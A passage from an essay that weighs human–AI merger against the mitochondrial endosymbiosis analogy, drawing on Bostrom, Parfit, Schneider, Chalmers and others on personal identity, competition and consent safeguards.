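If Bennett and Moran are right, losing control over replication helped mitochondria to last, so the poor results partly explain the good ones.

Lasting together does not show that either partner gained, because each may have lost the ability to live alone. Lynch and colleagues compare this to a duplicated gene whose two copies each lose a different part of the original gene's function. The cell then needs both copies to do what one used to do.

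Absorption looks better when compared with death. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* notes that an alga can benefit from living inside another cell if this is its only chance of surviving a harsh environment. The merger model applies the same comparison to people. The comparison is fair only if absorption and destruction are the only possible outcomes, but many microbes survived without merging.

### What people have that a bacterium lacks

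As far as anyone knows, a bacterium has no experiences, so it cannot mind losing its cell wall or regret that its descendants will depend on a host. A merger could damage people's experiences, plans, relationships and say in their own future, yet still leave them alive with plenty of descendants. Their relationships are also with particular individuals. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, writes that he wants his actual friends and family to be happy, not merely people with the same characteristics.

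An outcome can be good for a lineage and bad for its members, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, however those descendants live. Agüera y Arcas's example of battery chickens shows this. People do not usually treat having many descendants as the purpose of their lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that anyone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate as much sperm or as many eggs as they could, and few people do.

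The people alive during the change could also fare differently from their descendants. If AI took away someone's livelihood, the comfort of their great-grandchildren would not make up for it. Or one generation might live well on income from AI while its grandchildren lost any say in how the system treated them. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019), in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, conclude that many partnerships between microbes probably started with a host benefiting at its partner's expense, and that mutual benefits evolved later.

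Even an unbroken line of descendants may preserve very little of the original. In *Personal Identity* (1971), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined beings who are like people except that they reproduce by dividing in two. Each half remembers the original's life, so Parfit considered division as good as survival. But after enough divisions, a descendant may share none of the first being's memories, intentions or character. Parfit called the unbroken chain "continuity" and direct links such as shared memories "connectedness", and he thought connectedness mattered more. A merger with AI could similarly proceed in steps small enough for each generation to accept, and end with descendants who shared nothing their ancestors cared about.

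### Could competition remove what people value?

Agüera y Arcas is reassured by a long trend towards more composite and complex forms of life. Bostrom describes two futures in which complexity keeps increasing but what people value disappears.

One of Bostrom's scenarios begins with mind uploading, which means running a detailed model of a person's brain on a computer. The uploaded people find it cheaper to buy abilities than to keep them, so they pay for specialised modules to do their arithmetic, choose their words and eventually make their decisions. Anyone who insists on doing these things for themselves loses out over time to more efficient competitors. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological humans if the machines are conscious and their welfare matters, but he worries that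 nobody in this society would be there to enjoy the wealth. Slonczewski also describes people transferring skills to machines, and in Bostrom's scenario the transfer continues until no human part remains.

In the other future, minds remain conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work. Bostrom argues that people's taste for humour, art and friendship helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but may not help in future conditions. Average incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations, which is possible partly because people have few children and raise them slowly. Uploaded minds could double in number within days. Without limits on copying, their numbers would outgrow the economy until each earned barely enough to keep running.

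Bostrom considers the argument that play and art would last because they are useful signals. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit enough to carry it, and music or wit may similarly advertise human qualities. He doubts that this offers much protection, because auditors could inspect advanced minds directly, just as lenders today check bank statements rather than expensive watches. He also accepts that abilities might work best in roughly human bundles, since a module for mathematics may have to fit the module for language, but he sees no compelling reason to count on it.

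His own answer is to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that can enjoy their lives. A country that did this alone would become less productive than its rivals, so he thinks it would take a "singleton", a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top. This could be a democratic world government or a stable alliance of leading powers. He concedes that it could also make oppression global and permanent, which is a serious risk to take to avoid a danger that he does not claim is likely. His argument shows only that competition is not guaranteed to favour happy minds, not that it will favour joyless or unconscious ones.

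Bostrom would also count it as a disaster if people who enjoy life did not decline in number but controlled a shrinking share of the world's wealth, because others would use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. But this need not harm anyone alive at the time, since a small share of a much larger economy could still support good lives, as long as its owners could keep it.

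### Would the person who merged still exist?

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019), in a passage reprinted by Nautilus, that a merger might not preserve the person who chose it, even if it preserved consciousness and enjoyment. If microchips cannot support consciousness, using them to replace the parts of the brain responsible for it would end a person's conscious life, even if the body went on talking and acting as before. If chips can support it, enough changes might still replace that person with someone else.

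Whether absorbed people would survive depends on what makes someone the same person over time. If a person is essentially a living brain, replacing the brain ends the person. Many supporters of merging instead believe that a person is a pattern, the particular way their brain processes information, and that a computer could run the same pattern.

Schneider tests this view with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The android is healthy, but Jake finds himself still in the scanner, in his dying body. The two have the same pattern, yet Schneider argues that they are no more the same person than identical twins are. A supporter of the pattern view could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. The dying man would then be the real Jake, but uploading would not save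 anyone.

In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a product called Merge that moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They write that knowingly giving up a property essential to being oneself is "tantamount to suicide". They think no experiment could settle whether the customer had survived, because the resulting system would have the customer's memories and believe it was the same person either way. They therefore recommend avoiding enhancements that replace brain tissue and choosing biological ones instead.

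The philosopher David Chalmers offers the best answer to Schneider in *Mind Uploading* (2014). He imagines replacing 1 per cent of a man's brain each month with a circuit that does exactly the same job, until the whole brain is artificial after 100 months. If one of these steps killed the man, the everyday death of brain cells might also be killing people without their knowing it. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual replacement, but he would hesitate to undergo a procedure that destroyed his brain and started a copy. Jake's story is a weak objection to gradual replacement, because there are never two candidates for the same person.

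Weir is not convinced. He thinks he could survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, but not having a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike a brick, Chalmers's circuit does the work of the tissue it replaces. Weir replies that this helps only if doing the same work is enough to preserve a person, which is the point in dispute. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers about a closely related case, in which a machine destroys a person's body and rebuilds it from new matter. The survey found that 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent the view that the person dies.

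Parfit's thought experiment about fusion is closer to a merger because it has two partners. Two people's bodies grow into one while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up with memories of both lives. If one liked Palladio's buildings and planned to visit Venice, and the other liked Giotto's paintings and planned to visit Padua, the new person has both tastes and both plans. If one always voted Labour and the other Conservative, the new person is a floating voter. Parfit thought this was neither clearly survival nor clearly death, and concluded that what matters in survival can come in degrees. He later agreed with a critic that the case raises many doubts (Parfit 1987).

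If survival comes in degrees, the size of the partner matters. Someone who fused with one other person might keep about half of what made them distinctive, while someone who fused with an AI system holding the knowledge and aims of millions of people might keep almost nothing.

Weir uses Parfit's ideas to pose a dilemma for people who want to merge to live longer. If survival is a matter of degree, Parfit argued, personal survival does not matter, which removes much of the reason for merging. If survival is all or nothing, people have every reason to want it but no reliable way to tell which procedures they would survive. Weir concludes that on either view it is better to change people as little as possible.

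These arguments apply only to mergers that replace much of the brain. Someone who relies on AI for work, memory and decisions still has their own brain, and Musk's implant is meant to add a faster connection. For these people, the more pressing danger is the one Bostrom describes, that competition will leave little room for what they value.

### The case for giving up some independence

Nearly every human cell contains mitochondria, the descendants of a bacterium that merged with another cell. People don't feel diminished by this merger, but that is limited comfort, because an AI system that absorbed people would put them in the position of the mitochondria.

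Dependence on other people is a better precedent. Most city dwellers could not grow their own food or treat their own illnesses, but they typically live longer than people did when most families had to be largely self-sufficient. Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* argues that using technology to bind people into a collective mind could be desirable and help them flourish. Passages quoted on organism.earth define a hivemind society broadly, as one whose members together form a further agent of some moral significance, and suggest that people already take part in many minor ones.

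Bostrom notes that people usually value companies and states only for what they do for human beings. People close an institution without remorse when it benefits nobody, which is one reason depending on institutions can be good for people. Danaher and Petersen ask how far moral importance would shift from the people who merge to the agent they form. In an animal's cells it has shifted completely, since people care about mitochondria only for what they do for the animal. Joining a hivemind would be good for its members only if their welfare still counted.

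People might also keep separate minds inside a larger evolving whole. Shi points out that many biological collectives evolve as units without being single minds. Shi argues that people and AI could form one mind only if they maintained a shared understanding of events over time, used it across different kinds of thinking and could revise it. One test is whether a person's recollections change the AI's records and the AI's records measurably change what the person later remembers.

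Shi distinguishes five levels of integration between people and AI. People already use AI at the first two levels, as an external tool and as a support that organises information for them. The third level is emerging, with stable routines in which each partner's next step depends on the other's. The fourth, in which shared records make the whole system depend on its history, is possible. Nobody has established the fifth, in which people and AI think with a single shared understanding. Someone can find a navigation system indispensable without it becoming part of their mind.

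If Shi is right, people could join a new evolutionary individual and keep their own experiences and relationships. But people with separate minds can still be powerless, and Shi warns that AI can reshape a person's attention, memory and judgement well before the two form one mind. Errors in a shared record could also affect how people describe themselves.

### Choosing to merge

Someone who chooses a merger, knows what it involves and can leave is in a very different position from a captured bacterium. Parfit compared choosing a partner for fusion to choosing a spouse, and suggested a "trial fusion" to check that the two were compatible. Turner and Schneider want regulators to require sellers of brain enhancements to tell customers about the dispute over personal identity. They cite American medical centres that require patients to see a counsellor before genetic testing. Shi wants users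 to be able to reject, reinterpret or delete whatever AI adds to their memories.

Bostrom suggests a further safeguard, a "safety pact" in which a person gives trusted others the power to undo a change to their mind. They would use it if they believed the change had altered the person in a way the person would not have approved of beforehand. This addresses a problem with asking people afterwards, since a change to someone's values might also make them glad of it.

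Undoing a merger would be harder if it joined several minds. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) examines technology that could link people's brains directly, and lists loss of identity, psychological domination and loss of mental privacy among the possible harms. If one partner dominated the other, a joint wish to stay linked might be only the stronger partner's.

Competition could also make the choice less free. In Bostrom's account, groups that expect to lose out may give up what they value even before their rivals overtake them. People might likewise agree to merge because they expected to lose their jobs or influence if they refused.

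A merger that is reversible at first may become permanent, just as aphids can no longer breed normally without the bacterium *Buchnera*. People could keep a way out by still teaching the skills they hand over to AI and maintaining services that work without it, but this would cost money every year, and the benefit would be hard to see while the merger was going well. Children born into the merger would not have agreed to it, and they would need those skills and services even more than their parents if they wanted to leave.
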